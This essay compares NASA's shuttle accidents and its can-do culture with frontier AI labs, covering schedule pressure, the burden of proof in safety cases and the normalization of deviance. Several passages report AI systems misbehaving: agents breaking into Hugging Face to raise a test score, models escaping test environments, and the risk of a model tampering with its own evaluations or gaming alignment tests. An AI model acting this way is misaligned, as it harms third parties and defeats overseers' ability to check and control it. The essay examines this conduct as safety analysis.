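# NASA's "can-do" culture as a diagnosis of frontier AI labs

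## Two shuttle accidents and the finding about NASA's can-do culture

NASA's "can-do" culture is the belief, formed at the US space agency during the Apollo moon program of the 1960s, that the organization can meet any challenge. Two of NASA's space shuttles, the reusable spacecraft it flew from 1981, broke up in flight: Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The Columbia investigators listed the can-do attitude among the agency's faults. Some writers on AI safety now compare NASA in those years with the frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The comparison depends on the investigators' finding, which is more qualified than the phrase "can-do culture" suggests.

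### The accidents and their investigators

A space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters and a large external fuel tank. The boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On the morning of January 28, 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed to seal. Hot gas blew past the O-ring, the structure gave way, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate the accident. William Rogers, who had earlier served as secretary of state, chaired it, so people usually call it the Rogers Commission. It reported in June 1986.

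Columbia was also damaged during launch, when a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank at 81.7 seconds and hit the front edge of the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. The impact breached the panels that protected the wing from heat. The shuttle flew on for 16 days. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, and managers turned them down. On February 1, 2003, as Columbia reentered the atmosphere, superheated air came through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from the inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and again all seven crew members died.

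The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Columbia board) began work within two hours of the loss of signal. Its 13 members, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, had a staff of more than 120 and took nearly seven months. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) gave the organizational causes as much weight as the physical one, stating that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam."

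### What the board wrote about can-do

The Columbia board first mentioned NASA's can-do culture as praise. In section 5.2 of its report, a short history of NASA's human spaceflight culture, the board described an "exceptional" can-do culture that came out of Apollo, when the agency's people persisted with problems that looked impossible. As part of that culture, engineers tested things and worked on the hardware themselves, and NASA kept enough expertise in-house to check its contractors' work. NASA's people accepted that some failure was inevitable in space, and they prized attention to detail because it lowered the odds of failure.

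NASA's self-image caused trouble later, when it no longer matched the agency's conditions. After the moon landing, NASA's staff came to think of the agency as a "perfect place." But its share of the federal budget fell from almost 4 percent at the Apollo peak to about 1 percent or less, and its job changed from designing new spacecraft at any expense to flying the same vehicle repeatedly on a tightening budget. The board wrote that managers trying to preserve the old picture of NASA lost their ability to accept criticism, and so rejected the recommendations of many outside panels, including the Rogers Commission. The claim about the Rogers Commission is probably too strong. A few pages earlier, the board lists many changes that NASA made on the Commission's advice. It also lists one important change that NASA did not make, which was to create a safety office with direct authority over the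 whole agency.

Section 8.4 is harsher. The Columbia board wrote that the Rogers Commission had found NASA "blinded" by its can-do attitude, and called the attitude an Apollo relic that did not suit a shuttle program so short of time and parts that technicians were stripping one vehicle to launch another. The board tied the attitude to three beliefs among NASA's administrators: that the planned launch rate was achievable, that the shuttle was "operational" (a finished vehicle fit for routine service) when it was still experimental, and that they had little need to listen to outside experts. The board had documents to support the second and third points. An outside safety panel had told NASA in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as operational, and a review team had to repeat the message in 1999. The board described a different effect on engineers and planners, writing that can-do, taken too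 far, "can create a reluctance to say that something cannot be done."

For "blinded," the board cites pages 171 to 173 of the Commission's first volume, which are milder and make a slightly different point. There the Rogers Commission described NASA's "legendary" can-do attitude as an obstacle to flying more often, because an agency that cannot pass up an exciting challenge takes people and money away from dull but necessary work. In 1984, for example, NASA offered to retrieve two stranded communications satellites for the insurance companies that owned them. It planned the mission from nothing in ten months and succeeded, sending up an astronaut with a jet backpack to escort the satellites in. The Commission thought such feats should continue, but noted that they took resources from a program that had received only 65 percent of the spare parts it was supposed to have in stock. Challenger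 flew its last mission with 45 parts taken from other shuttles. The Commission added that NASA's officials were not yet willing to say that they lacked the resources for a change of plan.

The Commission's can-do passage is mostly about overcommitment, but the board turned it into a finding about perception. Another passage in the same chapter gives the board's reading some support. On page 165, the Commission suggests that managers may have forgotten that the shuttle was still in development, partly because of past success and partly because of "their own well-nurtured image of the program." That is much closer to blindness, though the sentence does not include the words "can-do."

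The board's formal statement of organizational causes, which Vaughan reprints in full in *System Effects*, does not mention can-do by name. The board first listed the compromises that won approval for the shuttle, years of tight resources, shifting priorities, schedule pressure, the mislabeling of the shuttle as operational, and the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight. It then listed cultural traits and practices: relying on past success instead of sound engineering, barriers that stopped safety information and stifled professional disagreement, poor integration of management across the program, and an informal chain of command outside the organization's rules. The causes closest to can-do are the "operational" label and the reliance on past success. Several of the others lay with the White House and Congress.

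### Vaughan's explanation is a different one

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote *System Effects*, spent most of a decade studying the Challenger launch and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. Her diagnosis overlaps with the board's, but her central claim is about conformity more than overconfidence. People writing about AI often treat the two as one diagnosis.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began her research. The first volume of the Rogers report had left readers with a picture of what she calls "amorally calculating managers," who knew the danger and broke their own rules to launch on time. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) retraces how she came to reject that picture. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial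 rule violations in the Commission's account against NASA's written procedures and found that none of them was a violation. In one case, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985, and a manager waived it before each later flight. The commissioners took "waived" to mean "ignored," but at NASA a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review.

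Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 on, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She found that engineers and managers had mostly agreed, and she judged their decisions "mistake, not misconduct." The same engineers who opposed the final launch had earlier produced the analyses that rated O-ring damage an acceptable risk. She calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Two conditions sustained it. One was what she calls a culture of production, where trading safety against cost and schedule was ordinary engineering practice. The other was structural secrecy, in which division of labor, hierarchy and routine reporting kept the seriousness of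 the problem from those who might have stepped in, without anyone hiding it.

On Vaughan's account, an organization of modest people who follow procedure can still drift into disaster, and their faithful rule-following is part of the reason nobody notices. Such an organization would be fairly safe if the can-do attitude were the whole problem. Chapter 8 of the board's report connects the two ideas, attributing the can-do culture before Challenger partly to a belief that NASA's many procedures had made the launches succeed.

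Her evidence is strong against the claim that NASA's managers broke the rules. It is weaker as proof that nobody gambled, since a manager can follow every procedure and still use the procedures to get the launch he wants. But people who believe the managers gambled now need to find evidence of it in the record.

The two accounts overlap because they largely share an author. Vaughan wrote most of chapter 8 herself, according to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how this happened. Admiral Gehman read her book two weeks after the accident and was soon recommending it to the other board members. She testified in April 2003, expecting a hostile reception, but found that the investigators already thought the foam was another case of normalized deviance. She then joined the staff. The board had much evidence of its own,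 but its chapter 8 cannot count as independent confirmation of her theory.

Vaughan's rule for comparing cases is stricter than most of the work that borrows from her. In *Theorizing disaster* she asks researchers to explain each case fully by itself before comparing it with another, because "it may not turn out to be an example of what we thought." The detail exposes differences and keeps researchers from bending a case to fit the theory. She used Challenger as an example, since she had chosen it as a case of misconduct and it turned out not to be one. She applied the rule to Columbia as well. NASA had classed damage to the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles as routine maintenance before the first shuttle flew, whereas it came to accept O-ring damage as normal over successive flights. Worried engineers wrote a series of memos before Challenger but none about the foam before Columbia. When she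 testified, she also saw no sign that schedule pressure had directly shaped the decisions about Columbia's damaged wing, but the board later found evidence that it had.

### Is culture the right thing to blame?

Some scholars who find the idea of organizational culture useful admit that it is hard to define. The political scientist Todd La Porte, a contributor to *NASA Cultures*, calls it a "slippery concept." NASA's leaders had the same difficulty. Vaughan recalls from her meetings with them that changing culture struck people trained in engineering as "fuzzy," and that many employees thought the board had condemned parts of the agency that were working well. She grants that the board gave only vague directions. In December 2003 NASA advertised for a contractor to analyze and fix its culture. It gave bidders about three weeks, later extended by ten days, and asked for data on cultural change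 within six months and a transformed culture within 36 months. Vaughan points out that this schedule repeated the agency's production pressure.

The board's own evidence poses a further problem for the can-do explanation in particular. In the same years that NASA flew with shedding foam, it grounded the fleet for other faults, sometimes for months, including bad wiring and cracked balls in a strut assembly. People who were simply unable to say that something could not be done would have flown with those faults too. NASA treated the faults differently because it had classified their risks differently, which Vaughan's theory explains better than a general attitude does. Can-do may still help to explain why the schedule was so full and why outsiders who questioned it had no effect.

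Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, object to the board's standard of comparison. The board had measured NASA against high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, and in chapter 7 of its report it held up three institutions as models. Boin and Schulman argue that the board misread the research on these organizations, and that in human spaceflight NASA "has never been, nor could it be," one of them. They propose judging it as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. The objection seriously weakens chapter 7 but has less effect on the can-do passages, because showing that administrators held a false belief about their vehicle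 doesn't require a model organization. It should still make people careful about faulting an AI lab for not resembling a high-reliability organization such as a nuclear submarine.

A more basic complaint is that explanations based on culture leave out power. Perrow (1999), in *Normal accidents*, raised it against Vaughan's reading of Challenger. He argued that managers had the authority to override the engineers and used it, and that an explanation through shared beliefs makes this hard to see. Silbey (2009) argues that the literature on safety culture as a whole neglects inequalities of authority and conflicts between legitimate interests. The best reply is that chapter 8 of the Columbia board's report is less purely cultural than its critics might expect. The board called the obstacles facing the engineers "political and organizational," and wrote that a person's rank decided how much weight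 their information carried. Vaughan also faults the Rogers Commission for saying nothing about managers' power over engineers. But the critics are right about the phrase "can-do culture," which describes an attitude that everyone shares and leaves out who could overrule whom.

### From NASA to AI

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside opened the discussion of organizational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with the Challenger accident. They used it to argue that expertise and good intentions do not prevent disasters, and recommended a stronger safety culture at AI developers. In late 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used Vaughan's phrase in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Both arguments start from Challenger, and neither depends on can-do culture. To apply the Columbia board's finding to an AI lab, a critic would need evidence that people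 there overrate what their organization can handle and discount outsiders because of it.

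## Mission, schedule and the burden of proof

NASA's optimism about its abilities became dangerous mostly through the launch schedule. Managers promised regular flights, planned around that promise, and came to treat delay as the main thing to avoid. People at frontier AI labs also work fast toward large promises, but in 2026 two labs slowed their own work.

### How a promise became a deadline

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the process by which the shuttle won approval in 1972 had produced unreasonable expectations, "even myths," about how it would perform. NASA tried to meet them and declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982. Unlike an operational vehicle, an experimental one can't be relied on to keep a timetable, because any flight may reveal a fault that takes months to fix.

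Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight office when the shuttle returned to service in 1988, didn't think the label "operational" had "fooled anybody within the program," but he called it a signal that NASA should not have sent to the public. After Challenger, NASA stopped calling the shuttle operational in the sense that an airliner is. But it kept planning as if a shuttle could be ready on or near any date it chose, even after technical problems had grounded the fleet three times for a month or more.

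A shortage of money made those plans riskier. After the Soviet Union collapsed, NASA could not get budget increases, but it kept its ambitions, including a costly space station. The shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA's overall budget lost 13 percent. The program's workforce, including contractors, shrank from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002.

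By 2001 the station was so late and so far over budget that NASA was, as the board put it, "on probation" with the White House and Congress. To win back their trust, managers committed to launching a shuttle on February 19, 2004 with Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core. The date was realistic when NASA approved it, and managers assumed they could move it if they had to. Delays then used up the spare time in the schedule, but the date did not change. By late 2002 NASA had to fit 10 launches into less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. Staff cut back some tests, planned to work through the holidays and prepared to add a third shift. People with the can-do attitude worked furiously to find spare days, and nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible. In December 2002, managers told NASA's administrator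 that the launch would most probably take place between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but their summary slide still listed February 19 as the target.

In October 2002, foam from a shuttle's external tank hit one of its boosters. Managers gave the tank's engineers until after the next launch to explain it. When foam hit Columbia in January 2003, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked mostly about the consequences for the following mission. Senior managers later denied any undue pressure to meet the launch date for Node 2, a space station module. Employees disagreed, and the accident investigation board sided with them, but it wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes. That caution seems right, because nobody can show that managers would have asked for pictures of Columbia's wing if Node 2 had been due a year later.

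### Why the burden of proof matters

In the last step, the burden of proof reverses, and those urging caution must show that proceeding is unsafe, instead of others having to show that it is safe. The Rogers Commission found that this happened before Challenger's launch, when NASA required its contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch."

When evidence is thin, the decision mostly depends on who has the burden of proof. Morton Thiokol's engineers had too little data on how O-rings behaved in the cold to prove either that the joint would fail or that it would hold. Challenger flew because the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous. If NASA's managers had instead had to prove that it was safe, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

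Schedule pressure encourages the reversal of the burden of proof. The drawbacks of a delay are definite and visible to everyone, while the danger is still disputed, so the person asking for the delay seems to owe an explanation. Managers can reverse the burden this way without deciding to take a risk.

### Missions and speed at the labs

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic makes a more elaborate case for staying near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices its builders make, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer. Rivals copy its safety techniques and compete with it for staff who care about responsible practices. Amodei calls this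 a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Some critics see overconfidence in this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. His earlier post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about, among other things, $500 billion in computing deals and a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and that Anthropic could have handled the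 comment better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse.

Amodei's list is fair evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. But the Race to the Top creates a difficulty that NASA did not have. Someone at Anthropic can sincerely believe that falling behind would make the world more dangerous, which gives them a safety argument against almost any delay, whereas nobody at NASA argued that launching Node 2 on time would make the shuttle safer.

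In July 2025, after leaving OpenAI, the engineer Calvin French-Owen described its working culture. Willison (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos," as a group of scientists and tinkerers, and then accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history. The company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there, and after little more than a year he had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues. He described a strong bias toward action. His team built and launched Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks, and he worked until 11 or midnight on most nights. He enjoyed it, and he thought that OpenAI had more people working on safety than outsiders assumed, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons. His account is good evidence of the pace, but he doesn't claim that the pace made anyone skip a safety test.

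The Washington Post had published a claim closer to that in July 2024. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and according to the Post, staff had to squeeze the tests for catastrophic risks into a week. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The order of events resembles NASA's, since the date came first and the tests had to fit it, but nobody has shown that longer testing would have changed the decision to launch.

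In a more recent example, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's testing and risks published in February 2026, that it had used the model under time pressure to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could tamper with its own tests in this way. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, highlights the passage.

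### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

On paper, Anthropic bears the burden of proof. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues claim by claim that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. One of the four arguments for the second claim is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, which is uncomfortably close to NASA's habit of reasoning from earlier flights. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow.

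In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing.

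METR has also examined Anthropic's case on another risk, from AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In the autumn, with much more access, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers.

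Anthropic is in a better position than NASA was in 1986, because it writes the case for safety and invites others to challenge it. But its models were already in use when METR found the case inadequate, and METR had no power to withdraw them. A lab that may go ahead even when its case fails carries only part of the burden of proof. METR still agreed that the risk was low, but its main reason for agreeing will weaken as the models become more capable.

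Perhaps no lab could meet a full burden of proof today. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on such tests. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could have fired foam at a wing panel to see what would happen. The Columbia board later did, and the foam made a large hole. Without a comparable test for AI, labs could have to halt if they must prove safety, but they can carry on if critics must prove danger.

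### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, and has since done so.

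These pauses count against the idea that labs cannot stop. They are less informative about the burden of proof, because OpenAI acted after its agents had done something alarming. Similarly, NASA grounded its shuttles after it found cracks and faulty wiring.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the large first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic had reported models escaping their test environments earlier in the year, so it already had some reason for caution, but nobody had to prove that the next model would be dangerous. NASA's shuttle managers, by contrast, kept their old target for Node 2 even though they expected it to be up to 45 days late, about as long as Anthropic's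 delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That describes what Anthropic gives up by pausing, but the benefit to everyone else is harder to judge because its rivals could go on training. Anthropic has made other sacrifices at the same time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that it was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

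All of these decisions were voluntary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the labs' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His point also applies to Anthropic's later delay, since the company chose how long the delay would last and can decide when the new standard has been met.

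### Poor NASA, rich labs and the Apollo comparison

The Columbia board traced NASA's schedule pressure partly to a lack of money and the loss of its rival. The labs have plenty of money and several rivals, so the causes of their schedule pressure are nearly opposite. A lab can hire testers whom NASA would have had to lay off, but money can't delay a competitor's launch, and investors expect something in return. The board told NASA to adopt a flight schedule that matched its resources, which NASA and the politicians overseeing it could do without losing a race. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind, which is why Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing even though all would be better off if they slowed together. Sober, modest people running a lab would feel the same pressure, so a can-do culture isn't needed to explain it.

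The Apollo program is a closer match for frontier AI labs because it was well funded and in a race. *What the Apollo programme teaches us* cites it as proof that rigor and speed can go together. The essay describes a sequence of missions in which NASA did not skip any steps or redefine any milestones because of schedule pressure. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA halted the program for 20 months. According to the essay, the Soviets did not pause, and they never reached the moon.

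Much of this history is wrong. NASA had planned to use its second crewed Apollo flight to test the lunar module, the landing craft, in Earth orbit. In August 1968 the module was running late, and managers began planning to send Apollo 8 around the moon without it. They also had intelligence that the Soviets might get people there first. NASA dropped another planned test, in high Earth orbit, altogether. Apollo 8's rocket, the Saturn V, had flown only twice, never with a crew, and on the second flight two engines had shut down early. The 20-month halt applied only to crewed flights, and NASA launched three uncrewed Apollo missions during it. The Soviets did pause, flying nobody for 18 months after a cosmonaut died in Soyuz 1 in April 1967.

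A weaker version of the lesson still holds. NASA redesigned the Apollo capsule after the fire, and it made the final decision to send Apollo 8 to the moon only after a successful crewed test of the new capsule. It combined careful engineering with a large risk, taken partly to keep to the schedule, and the mission succeeded. Apollo is therefore a poor model for a lab deciding whether it is safe to hurry.

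The essay's proposals are better than its account of history. It calls for an independent body with the authority to stop a lab from moving to the next capability level, and for giving outside evaluators at least 60 business days to assess a frontier model. Under such rules, a finding like METR's could delay a model's release.

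## How known faults come to be accepted as safe

A tight schedule gave NASA's managers a reason to keep flying, but they also believed the shuttle was safe, even though they knew that hot gas was damaging the boosters' O-rings and that foam was breaking off the external tank. This belief grew over years of official reviews, through the process Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

### From a surprise to a routine problem

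Both faults broke the shuttle's design requirements. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. NASA's specification for the external tank prohibited debris from the part of the tank where shedding would threaten the shuttle, except for normal wear caused by heating. But on the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shielding tiles. After the second flight, that November, inspectors found that gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

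Earlier evidence should have made the O-ring damage less surprising. In a 1977 test, the booster joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." The next year he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure."

In both cases an analysis then made the fault look tolerable. When O-rings eroded again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. The Rogers Commission found that NASA relied on that 5 percent margin to approve the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." The reasoning about foam was weaker. In June 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp, the foam around the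 fitting that attached the shuttle to its tank. NASA declared an "in-flight anomaly," which meant someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians repaired the tiles, and the review documents did not mention correcting the cause.

Those decisions became precedents. Engineers judged new damage by whether it fell within their "experience base," the range of problems they had already seen and survived. The Columbia board compared this base to an elastic waistband because it stretched to fit each larger deviation. During a January 1985 launch with the O-rings at 53°F, soot blew past two of the main rings in the joints between booster segments, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." It noted in an 18-page analysis that cold made such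 leaks more likely, but for NASA's top-level review the analysis was cut to a one-page chart that left out temperature.

That April, gas removed 0.171 inches from an O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint. The latest model had predicted at most 0.070. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, later asked the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, why this had not made him doubt the similar analysis for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that a low-pressure leak test had failed to reveal a bad seal, and that NASA had since raised the pressure. But Mulloy knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had O-ring trouble in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure on those joints, more than half the flights did.

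For foam, the equivalent of the experience base was the label "in-family." NASA introduced it after Challenger to draw attention to new kinds of problem, but it also drew attention away from old ones. NASA officially defined an in-family problem as one it had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood." It had experienced foam loss but did not understand why the foam came off. In 1992, foam loss led to the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called this an "accepted flight risk," and another said it was not a safety issue.

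The last step was to put the fault in a lower official category. After foam struck a booster on flight STS-112 in October 2002, the group that studied launch photographs recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew of. Managers assigned a lesser "action" instead. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that, because of this lower status, program rules did not require managers to discuss the incident at the readiness review for Columbia's last flight. The review documents contain no discussion of it.

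The Columbia board misdescribed how this last step happened with the O-rings. NASA ranked parts by what would happen if they failed. Losing a Criticality 1 part could destroy the shuttle, while a Criticality 1R part had a backup ("R" stood for redundant). The board wrote that NASA had "demoted" the booster joint from 1 to 1R before Challenger. But according to the Rogers Commission, NASA listed the joint as 1R in 1980 and moved it up to 1 in December 1982, after tests convinced managers at Marshall that the second O-ring might not work as a backup. In March 1983, a week before the next launch, NASA headquarters waived the requirement for a backup. Much of the paperwork still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident, and senior managers told the Commission they had still expected the second ring to work in most cases.

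People at NASA kept the old belief even after the agency strengthened the formal warning, so a better label alone would not have prevented the accident. The tracking system failed too. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, although engineers were still working on a fix. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission why he had drafted the request: "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, someone entered the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

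### How much does a run of safe flights prove?

NASA based much of its case for flying on the safe return of earlier flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers report, Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

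Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the program, so 24 had landed safely. If the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was 99.98 percent. The record was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely on the managers' estimate, which should have raised someone's confidence in that estimate from 50 percent to 56 percent if they had thought the two equally plausible. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to make the engineers' estimate look implausible, because a run that long would happen only 5 percent of the time if the risk was 1 in 100.

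Even this is generous to the managers, because it counts every flight as a success. Feynman pointed out that if the risk was not tiny, near failures should turn up along the way, and they did. NASA officials took reassurance from the damage, claiming a "safety factor of three" because gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. Engineers would say that the bridge had no safety factor, because its designers had not intended the beam to crack. The erosion model did not justify much confidence either, since some of the measurements behind it were twice as high as the fitted curve.

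NASA repeated the mistake with foam. At the readiness review after STS-112, one argument presented was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But even if foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had about a one in three chance of flying 112 times without losing a shuttle that way. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same spot. It had left out three earlier cases, and the Columbia board later found that foam came off there on about 10 percent of flights.

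The inference is even weaker for AI. The calculation assumes the same risk on every flight, which is an acceptable approximation for a shuttle that NASA flew repeatedly. But each new AI model is a different system, often with abilities its predecessor lacked. If each of ten successive models had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none would cause one. Their record would provide little evidence about the safety of an eleventh model that could do much more. Heavy use gives developers good evidence about a model's everyday faults, but less about failures that require a new capability or an opportunity that no earlier model had.

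### The case that AI labs are drifting

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to apply Vaughan's theory to AI. They studied Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and drew on earlier research to identify four mechanisms of drift: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are now at work in AI development. If so, a lab could complete all its safety procedures and still be heading for a disaster.

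Their evidence for production pressure is the competition among labs and between the United States and China. Nobody disputes the competition, but they also claim that the burden of proof has shifted, just as it did at NASA. They cite four works for this, three of them from 2014 to 2018, before today's race between labs began. Those works explain why a race might have this effect, but can't show that it has. The dispute over GPT-4o's rushed testing would be better evidence.

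Barkett and colleagues argue that developers gain false assurance by treating good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, so each release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. This mechanism is the closest to the O-ring story. Their main recent example, the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, fits it poorly because an escape is a warning rather than a reassuring result. To tell whether a lab is coming to accept such warnings as normal, we would need to see how it responds to the second or third.

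As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left labs and complained publicly that products came first. These departures are better evidence of a conflict over priorities than of secrecy in Vaughan's sense, since a leader who overrules a warning has still heard it. On oversight, they note that labs write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. They compare this to the 737 MAX, where Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. The comparison is good, but "erosion" implies that oversight used to be stronger. The regulator had decades of experience with the 737, while outside oversight of AI is only beginning.

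Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof," and that the departures and revised safety policies would also fit organizations that were learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure a worn O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a fault. The labs also think about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them so well, which meant choosing disasters, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often organizations drift without an accident or accept a fault that really is harmless.

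### Prompt injection and a model that debugged its own tests

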